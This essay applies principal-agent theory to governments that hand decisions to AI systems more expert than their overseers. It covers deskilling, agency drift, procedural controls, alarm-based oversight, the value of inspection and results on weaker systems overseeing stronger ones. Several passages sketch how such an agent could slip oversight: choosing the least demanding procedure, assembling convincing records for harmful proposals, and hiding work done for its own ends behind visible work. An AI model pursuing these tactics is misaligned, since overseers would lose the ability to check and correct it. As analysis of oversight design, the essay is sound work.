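A company that trains a general-purpose AI system pays for the system's knowledge before any government decides how much discretion to grant it. The system will know the same amount of chemistry whether it makes decisions or only advises, so Gailmard and Patty's argument gives the government no reason to grant discretion. Their argument against neutral experts also does not apply, because it depends on which people choose to stay in public service. Training could still produce a biased system, but the incentive to learn does not require one.

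The principal still has other reasons to delegate, such as fitting policy to circumstances and saving its own time. But a government that withheld discretion would no longer have to fear that its agent would stop learning.

Some of the incentive problem would move to the company. It might hesitate to adapt a system to one tax authority's records if the authority could cancel the contract a year later. A long contract would then serve the same purpose as tenure, though the government could reward the company with money instead of influence over policy. Each investigation also uses computing power, so a company paid a fixed fee per case would have reason to have the system investigate less thoroughly.

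### The principal's reasons to stay informed

Epstein and O'Halloran found that an informed agency weakens a congressional committee's incentive to gather information itself. The spatial model suggests that this effect can be large and that it grows with the legislature's ignorance. In the example with a bias of 2 and shocks between −10 and 10, learning the shock for itself is worth 33.3 to a legislature without an agent, but only 3.47 to one that delegates with the best cap. With shocks between −1,000 and 1,000, delegation reduces that value from about 333,000 to less than 4.

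It is sensible for the legislature to let its own expertise go as long as the agent's bias stays at 2. If the bias later rose to 6 under the same cap, the legislature's loss in the narrower case would rise from 3.47 to about 25. If it still had its own experts, it could take the decision back and lose nothing, but without them it would have to tolerate the more biased agent, because deciding in ignorance would be worse.

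### Evidence that people lose skill

People may also lose skills they already have. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines people as deskilled if, after repeated help from an algorithm, they make worse unaided decisions than they would have made had they never been helped. Deskilling is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same person both with and without that earlier help.

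The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The AI ran only on some days, so the doctors still did some procedures without it. In roughly the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

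AI is not the only possible cause of the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the drop (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients in those months, a smaller share than they had found earlier without it. The average number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed.

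A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After the AI period, they showed no clear gain or loss once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients.

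The Norwegian results make a drop as large as the Polish one look unlikely for these experienced doctors, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. But the AI had not improved these doctors' detection rate, so they may have relied on it very little.

Experiments with learners give more reason for concern. According to *Brainrot* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied 52 novice software engineers and found that those with access to AI understood concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though this may be because people who found the puzzles hard asked more often. Later performance depended more on how much reasoning people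 still did themselves than on how often they asked for help.

These studies look at people who do a task, while a principal has to judge how well someone else does it, which sometimes takes much less skill. But an official who checks an AI system's tax assessments needs much of the skill it takes to make them, and could lose that skill without practice.

A government can also lose expertise when it stops employing experts. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, found no sign of this in US federal agencies between 2019 and 2024. As agencies' workforces shifted towards occupations whose tasks AI could affect, the share of routine jobs fell and expert roles expanded. But they measured which jobs AI could affect, not whether agencies used it, so the findings do not show what happens after an agency starts to rely on AI.

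### Failure by success

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) apply principal-agent theory to governments' reliance on AI and identify three problems. People may be unable to understand how the system decides (assessability), a government may cut so much human expertise that it can no longer reverse the delegation (dependency), and people may be unable to challenge decisions effectively (contestability). They suggest that these problems could produce "failure by success", in which faster and cheaper services win public support for AI, governments use more of it, and the loss of control becomes apparent only later.

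They tested how people react to these problems in a survey experiment with about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three descriptions of how a government might handle a task, one each on tax, welfare benefits and bail. For each task, participants saw one of five versions at random. One version described human officials, and another described an AI system with advantages such as faster tax refunds. The other three described the same advantages but each added one of the three problems.

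In the dependency version of the tax example, the government had laid off many of its auditors and then lacked the expertise to find the cause of systematic errors in self-employed people's returns. In the contestability version, overworked officials signed whatever the AI proposed, and the AI was also the first to review objections. In the assessability version, the manufacturer refused to disclose the system's rules, and the system gave no reasons for its decisions.

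| Version | Perceived loss of control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | about 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependency | 5.43 |
| Benefits and poor contestability | 5.36 |
| Benefits and poor assessability | 5.43 |

Trust in government rose from 3.21 with human officials to 3.71 when participants read only about the AI's benefits. It fell below 3.21 when participants also read about any of the three problems, and 66 to 71 percent of those participants wanted the state to use less AI. The share of participants who felt a loss of control, scoring above the midpoint of the scale, was 45 percent with human officials and 82 percent in the dependency version.

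The result for AI with benefits is the most informative, because participants felt less in control even though the description mentioned no problems. The larger effects are harder to interpret, because the versions that described problems presented serious failures as facts, in strong language, while the version with human officials mentioned only delays and careless mistakes. People might have reacted just as badly to human officials who gave no reasons and ignored objections.

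The experiment also measured feelings about imaginary governments at a single moment, so it could not test whether early success leads to later failure. Wuttke and colleagues' account of how it might is still plausible, because success is much easier to see than dependency. Voters notice when their tax refunds arrive sooner, but few would know whether the tax authority still employed anyone who could do the work without the AI.

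## Agency drift and procedures written in advance

A government that no longer employs its own experts will struggle to undo what its agent has done. Even a well-informed legislature faces a milder version of this problem, because the agency acts first and the legislature must then pass a new law to change the result. Policy can therefore move away from what the legislature intended when it delegated, which political scientists call agency drift or bureaucratic drift.

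### The agency moves first

The spatial model needs one addition to represent drift. Once the agency has brought about an outcome *x*, the principal can restore its ideal of 0, but doing so costs it *k*. Leaving the outcome alone costs it *x*². It therefore leaves alone any outcome for which

*x*² ≤ *k*

If *k* is 9, the agency can hold any outcome between −3 and 3. An agency that wants 2 gets it, while one that wants 5 settles for 3 because the principal would reverse anything further. The principal never has to carry out its threat, but it can lose as much as 9.

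The threat works only because the principal can see *x*. If it can't, an agency that wants 5 gains nothing by stopping at 3, and the principal has to rely on what agencies usually want. Suppose three in four want 1 and the rest want 5. The principal loses 7 on average if it leaves decisions alone, less than the 9 it would lose by intervening, so it never intervenes and loses 25 when the agency wants 5. If the two kinds were equally common, the average loss would be 13, and the principal would reverse every decision, including those that missed its ideal by only 1.

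A principal that sees the outcome may still not know which policy would produce an outcome of 0. If it can only restore the old policy, and that policy gave an outcome of 4, reversal leaves it with a loss of 16 on top of the 9. The total of 25 equals the loss from an outcome of 5, so the agency can keep any outcome up to 5 without being reversed.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explain why an agency's policy change is often so hard to reverse. The new policy gains supporters who will defend it, and some members of the coalition that passed the original law may also prefer it. A new law normally needs the House, the Senate and the president, so any one of them can block a reversal if it likes the change. Even a legislature that catches every deviation may be unable to restore its original bargain, because the next round of bargaining starts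 from the agency's policy.

Their main example is air pollution. In 1972 a federal court read the Clean Air Act as requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to stop clean areas from becoming significantly dirtier, which McCubbins and colleagues argue Congress had not intended. The EPA issued rules to do this in 1974. After long debate, Congress passed a law in 1977 that differed little in substance from those rules. The change in policy began with a court rather than the agency. McCubbins and colleagues also infer what each chamber wanted partly from the bills it wrote, so the episode is more useful as an illustration of their theory than as a test of it.

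If legislators can't rely on correcting an agency afterwards, they can try to shape its decisions beforehand. Writing the exact policy into law would waste the agency's expertise, but procedures let legislators influence decisions whose content they can't foresee. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, the three scholars hypothesised in a 1987 article that much of administrative law exists to help elected politicians keep control of policy.

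### Notice, comment and reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most federal agencies to announce that they are considering a rule, invite comments, deal with the evidence they receive and explain their decision. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

Advance notice lets the principal step in while the old policy is still in force. If the old policy gave an outcome of 0, and stopping a proposal takes 1 unit of effort while repealing a finished rule takes 9, the agency can keep in place only outcomes between −1 and 1. McCubbins and colleagues mention that one easy way to stop a proposal is to add a clause to a spending bill that forbids the agency to spend money on it.

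In practice the warning often comes late. *Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, 2015) reports that agencies have frequently settled a rule's content, after private meetings with interest groups, before they announce it. A few organised groups send most of the comments that matter. The paper cites Cuéllar's study of a Treasury rule on financial privacy, which found that individuals sent most of the comments but few of them knew the difference between a regulation and a statute. The number of rules is also a problem. Agencies completed more than 2,800 in 2013, while Congress passed 72 laws.

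Advance notice of a rule would still work if the expertise gap were much wider, because nobody needs technical knowledge to learn that a rule is coming. Comments would lose value, since critics would have to find flaws in reasoning they could not follow. The requirement to give reasons would lose the most value, because reasons are evidence of a good decision only if the agency would have had trouble producing them for a bad one.

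Suppose a legislature thinks half of an agency's proposals would serve it well, and the agency can assemble a convincing record for 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. A convincing record then raises the legislature's confidence that a proposal is good from 50 to 82 percent. If a more capable agency can assemble a convincing record for every good proposal and 95 percent of the bad ones, such a record raises that confidence only to 51 percent, even though it might look much better than the earlier records.

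Procedure also restrains agencies because following it takes work. An AI agent might draft a record and answer thousands of comments in an afternoon, so the work would no longer slow it down. A fixed 30-day waiting period still would, but legislators might need far longer than that to read what the agent had written.

### Who takes part

Legislators can also decide whose information and complaints the agency has to deal with, which McCubbins and colleagues call stacking the deck. Elaborate hearings favour groups that can afford lawyers and already hold much of the relevant data. An agency with its own research budget depends less on such groups.

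The Consumer Product Safety Commission is one of McCubbins's examples. Congress made the commission contract out the writing of its rules but gave it too little money to pay for the work, so only groups willing to bear the cost themselves took part. These were mainly consumer organisations and testing bodies sponsored by manufacturers. In 1981 Congress changed the process again and required the commission to give trade associations a chance to write voluntary standards.

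Environmental groups gained a similar advantage from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which required federal agencies to file environmental impact statements for their projects. The groups could now take part in decisions early and sue if a statement was inadequate. After a court applied the act to nuclear plants in 1971, McCubbins writes, construction of new plants effectively stopped. Utilities ordered none between 1978 and 1985 and cancelled every project planned after 1974. Slower growth in electricity demand than utilities had expected and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also contributed.

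The act does not forbid an agency from going ahead with a harmful project if the agency has properly described the harm. It constrains agencies largely through delay and the risk of losing in court. An agent that could quickly write a legally sound statement would face little of either. Callander, Lambert and Matouschek's model suggests that the agent might even gain influence by writing the statement if it could choose which facts about the alternatives to include.

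McCubbins and colleagues describe a more ambitious use of the same idea, which they call mirroring. The legislature gives the groups that fought over a law a similar place in the agency's procedures, so that the agency faces the same pressures the legislature did. When the House and Senate created a National Commission on Air Quality in 1977 to study the new clean-air rules, they disagreed about who should sit on it. They settled on eleven members, no more than a third of whom could have an interest in a regulated business. Under mirroring, legislators don't need to know which policy they will want in ten years, only whose views should count. If those groups change their minds, policy can change with them without a new law.

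Mirroring thus requires very little expertise from the legislature but more from the groups. A farmers' organisation with a guaranteed seat can protect its members only if it can tell which decisions will hurt them, so the seat does little to protect them when the effects are too obscure or too slow for the organisation to recognise.

### Burdens of proof and expiry dates

When a decision's effects are uncertain, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. American law requires a drug company to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to prove that a chemical was hazardous before restricting it.

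Take a substance that, on the best available evidence, has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, and suppose that proof means 95 percent certainty. Its maker cannot prove it safe and the EPA cannot prove it dangerous. The substance stays off the market as a drug and goes on sale as an industrial chemical, on exactly the same evidence. McCubbins wrote in 1999 that the EPA had been unable to regulate any of some 50,000 chemicals under the act, apart from those posing an imminent risk. (Congress tightened the law in 2016, and the EPA now has to reach a finding on each new chemical before companies may make it.)

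Legislators can change policy by moving the burden of proof, without giving an agency new instructions about the result. Airlines that wanted to enter a route once had to show that they would not harm the carriers already flying it, which was difficult because they were entering to take some of those carriers' profits. Congress later required the existing carriers to show instead that a newcomer would make their routes unprofitable. McCubbins credits this change with deregulating the airlines.

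A legislature that did not understand an agent's work at all could still place a burden of proof on it, by requiring it to leave every existing rule in place unless it proved that a change would be an improvement. But somebody would have to judge the proof. A drug trial helps the judge because the result depends on what happens to patients, which a company cannot alter by arguing well. If the proof consists of analysis that only the agent can follow, the judge again learns very little from a convincing case. The judge could reject every case, which would be safe in that nothing would change, but the principal would then get nothing from the agent's expertise.

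A sunset clause ends an agency's authority on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the legislature no longer has to pass a law to stop drift. Suppose again that passing any law adds 9 to the principal's loss, and that the principal can only choose between the agency's policy and the outcome without it. The principal will renew only if *x*² + 9 is no more than its loss from letting the authority lapse.

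| Outcome without the agency | Furthest outcome the agency can hold, no sunset | Furthest outcome the agency can hold, with sunset |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 9.5 |

In the first row, the clause cuts the possible drift almost in half. In the second, it makes little difference, because the principal would be so badly off without the agency that it would renew the agency's authority almost regardless of what the agency had done. A government that has dismissed its auditors is in this position. Letting authority expire takes no expertise, but the threat is credible only if the government could manage without the agent. The table also assumes that the principal can see *x* when the renewal comes up. If it cannot, the agency has no reason to limit its drift, and the legislature must guess whether to renew.

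### Drift by later coalitions

Drift can come from the legislature as well as the agency. The legislators who pass a law may lose the next election, and their successors may change the policy or press the agency to apply it differently. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, calls this legislative drift; others call it coalitional drift. In *The Political Economy of Law*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, writing jointly as McNollgast, describe procedures as a way for elected officials to shape the decisions of courts and future politicians as well as agencies.

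Protecting against one kind of drift can expose the legislature to the other. Suppose the enacting coalition wants policy at 0, the agency wants it at 2, and a rival coalition that wants it at 6 will take power with probability *q*. The enacting coalition's loss is the square of the distance between policy and 0. If the agency obeys whoever is in power, the enacting coalition expects to lose 36*q*. If the law insulates the agency from politicians, the agency sets policy at 2 and the enacting coalition loses 4. Insulation is better for the enacting coalition whenever *q* is above one in nine.

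Legislatures insulate agencies by putting a board in charge, staggering its members' terms, forbidding the president to remove them without cause, or letting the agency raise its own funds. Gersen cites a study by Craig Volden that found American state legislators used insulated boards more when they were less certain of the political future.

De Figueiredo and Stiglitz argue that insulation can serve democracy, for instance by letting a legislature commit to low inflation. But voters who elect the rival coalition may well want policy to change, and to them the insulated agency is the one drifting. The calculation also depends on the agency's bias being known and fixed. If the rival has an even chance of winning, insulation is worthwhile up to a bias of about 4.2. Beyond that, the enacting coalition does better leaving the agency under political control, even with its opponents in charge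 half the time. A principal that cannot tell what a far more expert agent wants, or whether the agent's aims will change, has good reason to prefer drift by its successors, which voters can at least reverse.

### Control or information?

Critics doubt that procedures control agencies the way McCubbins and colleagues suppose. Gersen accepts that procedures affect policy but sees little reason to think that they do so predictably enough to give Congress control. An agency that must hold hearings still decides what to do after them. Interest groups may not want what legislators want, and could collude with the agency. Procedures also have other purposes, such as fairness and legitimacy, so their existence is weak evidence of a plan for political control.

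*Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Balla 1998) gives the critics some support. It examined comments on a new Medicare system for paying doctors. If the procedure had stacked the deck as Congress intended, the agency should have been most responsive to the doctors the reform was meant to help. Instead, it was more responsive to doctors who expected their fees to fall. Balla adds that Congress may still have influenced the agency by other means.

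One reply is that information is a means of control. The 1987 article argued that procedures make the threat of sanctions more effective by requiring agencies to collect and share politically relevant information. The model partly supports this. If procedures let the principal see *x*, an agency that wants 5 will stop at 3, and the principal's loss falls from 25 to 9. But information does not reduce drift of less than 3, because the principal would still lose more by reversing it than by accepting it.

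McCubbins also points to evidence that agencies follow changes in Congress without any new law. In one study, the Federal Trade Commission changed the kinds of cases it brought after the 1978 election altered the Senate committee that oversaw it. Other scholars have challenged that study, as Gersen notes. Even if the study is right, it shows only that an agency followed the current committee, not that policy kept to the bargain an earlier Congress made.

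Agencies can also choose which procedures bind them. An agency has to invite comments before it issues a rule that creates new legal obligations, but not before it publishes an interpretation of an existing rule or a general statement of policy. Gersen describes how much trouble courts have had telling these apart. Farber and O'Connell (2014), in *The Lost World of Administrative Law*, argue more broadly that the 1946 act and the classic court rulings under it assume a kind of government that has largely disappeared, in which a single agency follows the procedures in its statute and a court then reviews the agency's reasons. An agent that understood the rules much better than its overseers would presumably find the least demanding procedure more quickly.

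Courts are usually expected to enforce procedure, and they do set rules aside when an agency has failed to respond to serious objections. After the 1984 case *Chevron*, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. This shifted part of the oversight of expert agencies to judges from politicians, who could influence an agency's reading through appointments and budgets.

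The ruling concerns the meaning of laws, and judges still give agencies more leeway on questions of fact. A court can therefore stop an expert agent from claiming a power that Congress never granted, even without understanding the agent's science. It is much less able to tell whether the agent has used a granted power for the purpose Congress intended, because it would have to rely largely on the record the agent compiled.

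## Police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight

Legislators, unlike judges, do not have to rely on the record an agency compiles. They can investigate the agency themselves or wait for someone to complain. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) called the first method police-patrol oversight and the second fire-alarm oversight, terms that political scientists still use.

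In police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies or holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules that help citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, object to them and seek a remedy. These rules include rights to see documents, comment on regulations and sue. Congress then investigates when it hears a complaint.

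### Why legislators prefer alarms

Scholars had seen few patrols and concluded that Congress neglected oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that legislators benefit more from alarms. On patrol, legislators spend most of their time on decisions that nobody objects to, and because they review only a sample, they can miss decisions that hurt their supporters. With an alarm, the people who complain do most of the work to find the problem, and the legislator gets the credit for fixing it. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) give the example of the House committee whose investigation of the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig let its members show their commitment to safety.

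Alarms also help when a law is vague. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, Congress often states its goals so vaguely that an inspector would struggle to tell whether an agency had violated them. A complaint at least identifies someone who thinks the agency did.

An agency that expects complaints has reason to avoid provoking them. If the alarms work well, there will be few complaints and investigations, so a lack of visible oversight need not mean neglect. But complaints and investigations would also be rare if the agency were doing harm that nobody had noticed.

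### Learning from a witness who may lie

The people who raise alarms usually have a stake in the decision. Lupia and McCubbins therefore ask when a legislature can learn anything from them. In their model, an agency has proposed a policy to replace the existing one, and the legislature does not know exactly what the proposal would do. Play runs in this order:

1. A third party who knows what the proposal would do reports that it is better or worse for the legislature than the existing policy. The report may be a lie.
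2. With probability *v*, an independent source reveals the truth. A third party who lied then pays a penalty *t*.
3. The legislature may pay for an inspection that reveals the truth.
4. The legislature accepts or rejects the proposal.

Four things can make the alarm system informative: an expected penalty for lying (*t* times *v*), a good chance that the third party wants what the legislature wants, a chance of independent verification, and a proposal process that visibly uses the agency's resources. An agency that spends resources on a proposal must expect to gain from it, so the proposal can't be a trivial change. If all four are missing, the legislature learns nothing from alarms, and if inspection is also too expensive, it has in effect abdicated.

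In Lupia and McCubbins's numerical example, policies run from 0 to 1, and each player's loss is the distance between the policy and its ideal. The legislature wants 0.5, the agency wants 0.1 and the existing policy is 0.2. The legislature thinks the agency's proposal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. It expects to lose 0.25 by accepting the proposal and 0.3 by keeping the existing policy, so it accepts. But the agency has proposed 0.1, so the legislature loses 0.4.

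An inspection would have prevented this. But given what the legislature believed beforehand, inspecting would have lowered its expected loss only from 0.25 to 0.21. The legislature would therefore have inspected only if an inspection cost less than 0.04.

Now suppose an interest group also knows what the proposal is. The group secretly wants 0.1, like the agency, but the legislature thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it wants 0.5. The group reports that the proposal is better, and the legislature believes it and accepts. The legislature had good reason to trust the group, but the report did not help it. If the group faces an expected penalty of 0.1 for lying, however, it no longer gains by lying, because moving policy from 0.2 to 0.1 is worth only 0.1 to it. It truthfully reports that the proposal is worse, and the legislature rejects the proposal.

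A penalty deters only lies that are worth less than the penalty. Lobbyists who mislead a legislator may lose their access, which is probably enough to keep them honest about routine matters. They would have more reason to risk losing access over a decision worth billions to their clients, so the same penalty protects the legislature less as the stakes rise. An opposing group can make lying riskier if it knows enough to catch the lie.

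The legislature can seldom rely on a witness who shares its aims. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that the groups affected by a regulation usually want something more extreme than either Congress or the agency does. She adds that Congress generally knows what these groups want. For example, it probably knows how strict the Sierra Club or the National Coal Association wants air standards to be, even when it is unsure what the current standards achieve.

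A witness with known and fixed views may be of little use. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) notes that civil engineers will report that the nation's roads and bridges are in poor shape whatever their condition, so voters learn nothing from the report, although silence from the engineers might be good news. The paper also describes work by the economist Canice Prendergast on one-sided complaints. People complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one, so an agency that hears only from people it refused has a reason to be too generous.

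Cameron and Gordon find that an election challenger's alarms can be very informative, because a challenger gains by exposing any mistake the incumbent makes. But voters must be able to verify the evidence with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss it as fake, and voters may well ignore it.

### Alarms under an extreme expertise gap

Lupia and McCubbins assume that the third party already knows what the proposal would do. When the agent is far more expert than everyone else, there may be no such third party. Someone would instead have to notice a harm, trace it to the agent's decision and convince the principal.

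A person whose disability payments stop can easily raise an alarm. She notices at once, the letter she receives names the agency, and she can show it to her representative. Suppose instead that an agent makes thousands of decisions about building permits, bus routes and utility charges across a city, and that these decisions raise rents 3 percent above what they would otherwise have been. Tenants would notice that rents were high, but they could not easily tell which decisions were responsible or whether rents would have risen anyway. Even a tenant who worked it out would have to explain the reasoning to officials who could not follow it, while the agent offered a better-argued account.

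The chance that an alarm works is the product of the chances that each step succeeds. If every step succeeds 90 percent of the time, alarms catch 73 percent of harmful decisions. If every step succeeds half the time, they catch 12.5 percent. Suppose one decision in five is harmful and there are no false alarms. In the first case, hearing no complaint lowers the chance that a decision was harmful from 20 percent to about 6 percent. In the second, the chance falls only to about 18 percent, so the principal learns very little from the silence.

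Even a good alarm sounds only after the harm has begun, so it cannot protect a principal against irreversible mistakes. It also has no effect unless someone acts on it. Hall and Miler (2008) note that scholars know much more about the procedures that produce alarms than about how individual legislators respond to them.

### How much Congress patrols

Congress does more patrolling than the argument for fire-alarm oversight would suggest. MacDonald (2023) describes research by the political scientist Joel Aberbach, who found that large, experienced committee staffs had built up good sources of information about the agencies they watched. Aberbach later counted the days committees spent on hearings unconnected with legislation and found that oversight was still high in the late 1990s.

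Hearings are only the most visible part of oversight. For *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin and Moore (2023) obtained a list of the documents that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, sent to the main oversight committee in each chamber between 1999 and 2021. The list contained 6,248 documents, or roughly 280 a year. Some reported that an agency was doing well, and a system that relied on complaints would be unlikely to produce such reports. Selin and Moore conclude that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

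Police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight often overlap. A committee may ask for an audit after receiving a complaint, so the number of documents is not a count of patrols. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica revealed a Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about the deaths of migrants. A House committee then investigated for two years. Its staff read posts, emails and inspectors' reports, and found that the agency had known about the misconduct for years. The committee never held a hearing on it, so a count of hearings would miss the investigation.

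Patrolling may also have declined. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* summarises a study by Elaine Kamarck, who found that Congress still responded to scandals but was less willing to monitor agencies in advance. Selin and Moore found that the two committees relied less on the GAO over time. Committees also pay less attention to the executive when their own party holds the White House, according to Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (2023). Each overseer may also be tempted to leave the work to another.

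Scholars disagree about how much this oversight achieves. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein concludes that it significantly affects how agencies behave. Selin and Moore see little evidence that reviewing agencies' work makes them more responsive to Congress, though they add that changes can take years to appear and are hard to trace to a cause.

### What an inspection is worth

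A patrol's value depends on how often it finds what it is looking for. Suppose an agent's proposal has an 80 percent chance of benefiting the principal by 10 units and a 20 percent chance of doing 50 units of harm. Accepting it unchecked has an expected value of 8 − 10 = −2, so a principal who cannot tell which outcome will occur rejects it and gets 0, even though the proposal is probably good.

Now let the principal inspect at a cost of 1. The inspection always passes a good proposal and catches a harmful one with probability *s*. The principal's expected gain is

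8 − 10(1 − *s*) − 1 = 10*s* − 3

so inspecting pays only if *s* is more than 0.3. A perfect inspection would be worth 7.

A wider expertise gap lowers *s* because the inspector understands less of what the agent has done. It also raises the cost of inspection, since the inspector needs more time, staff and equipment to understand the agent's work.

| Chance of catching a harmful proposal | Gain if inspection costs 1 | Gain if inspection costs 4 |
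|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −3 |

When the gain is negative, the principal goes back to rejecting everything and gets no benefit from the agent's expertise.

A high catch rate is not enough if the inspector also rejects good proposals. An inspector who rejected half of all proposals at random would catch half the harmful ones, but the principal would lose 2 units on average. Higher stakes also require a higher catch rate. If harmful proposals each did 1,000 units of damage instead of 50, the inspector would have to catch more than 96 percent of them for it to be worth letting the agent propose anything.

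A more capable agent might make better proposals too. If a good one were worth 100 and a harmful one still did 50 units of harm, the principal would expect to gain 70 by accepting every proposal without inspecting it. Inspecting would then be worthwhile as long as it caught more than a tenth of the harmful proposals. But it would raise the principal's expected gain by at most 9, so a busy principal might well stop inspecting.

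### When the overseer sees only part of the work

Overseers often see some of an agent's work much better than the rest. Courts, for example, judge an agency's procedure better than its science. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson 2007) models an agency that can improve a rule through two kinds of effort. The overseer sees only one kind and can only approve or reject the rule. Both want a good rule, but they may disagree about how good it must be to justify replacing the existing policy.

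Suppose the quality of the rule is 8 times the sum of the square roots of visible and hidden effort, and the burden on the agency is the square of its total effort. Without oversight, the agency puts 1 unit into each, which gives a quality of 16 and a burden of 4. If an overseer will approve the rule only when it expects a quality of at least 17.3, the agency raises its visible effort to 1.86 and cuts its hidden effort to 0.64. It cuts hidden effort because each unit of effort becomes more burdensome as the total grows, and extra hidden work would not raise the quality the overseer expects. Quality rises to 17.3 and the burden to 6.25. Splitting the same total effort evenly would have given a quality of 17.9.

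Oversight has made the rule better but has also wasted some of the work. Whether the public gains depends on what the effort uses up. If it uses up only officials' leisure, the public gets a better rule and loses nothing, provided the overseer is not so strict that the agency stops trying. But if the effort takes money from other public programmes, and the public values the existing policy at 17.3, as the overseer does, then the public gets 17.3 if the agency does nothing, 12 from a rule without oversight (16 minus 4) and about 11 from a rule with it. In this case partial oversight is worse than none, and banning the rule would be better than either.

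Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson also find that the agency has no reason to hide its work, because showing all of it would let the agency satisfy the overseer with less effort. This result depends on both sides agreeing about what makes a rule better. An agent with quite different aims could satisfy the overseer with the visible part of its work and use the hidden part for its own purposes, so it would have good reason to keep that part hidden.

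### Work that is easy to check

The best reason for optimism about patrols is that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could have read that much in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

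The computer did not need to be as good at mathematics as Claude, and Claude's motives did not affect the result. In the terms of the inspection example, *s* was close to 1 and inspection took little effort, however large the expertise gap. A principal could therefore tell the agent to deliver its work in a form that a simple, trusted program can check.

Some public decisions are easier to check than to make. Drawing electoral districts that satisfy many legal requirements is hard, but anyone with the census figures can check whether the districts have equal populations. A program can confirm that a hospital rota never leaves a ward without a nurse, or that a tax authority applied the published rates to the income a person declared. Engineers can prove that railway signalling software never sends two trains onto the same stretch of track, provided the equipment behaves as they assumed.

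Most of the decisions that make delegation attractive cannot be settled by a proof. A correct proof would settle the Riemann hypothesis because it is a short statement with an agreed meaning. If an agency predicts that an air standard will save a thousand lives, checking its argument cannot establish whether the prediction is true, because that depends on how pollution affects lungs and what manufacturers and car buyers do over decades. A program can confirm that electoral districts have equal populations, but people disagree about what would make them fair. Congress could check part of the base-closing commission's work, such as the arithmetic behind the claim that each closure would pay for itself within six years, but not how much a base would matter in the next war.

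Decisions whose results appear quickly fall between these extremes. Anyone can compare a forecast of next month's hospital admissions with the actual figure a month later, even though nobody can verify it today. A principal could delegate these decisions and keep those with slow or irreversible results.

A principal may also do better by accepting a less ambitious proposal that is easier to check. Suppose a good version of the checkable proposal would yield 8 instead of 10, and a check that reduces the payoff by 1 would catch every harmful version. The principal's expected gain would be 5.4. The more ambitious proposal would be better only if its inspection caught more than 84 percent of harmful versions.

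### How well weaker overseers do

AI researchers have measured how often a weaker system can successfully oversee a stronger one on work that nobody can verify mechanically. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) used four games that pit an overseer against a more capable system. They measured the gap in general ability on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger player would score about 91 percent in ordinary play. The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed across such a gap if people could also use systems of intermediate strength as overseers.

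| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden liars | 13.5% |
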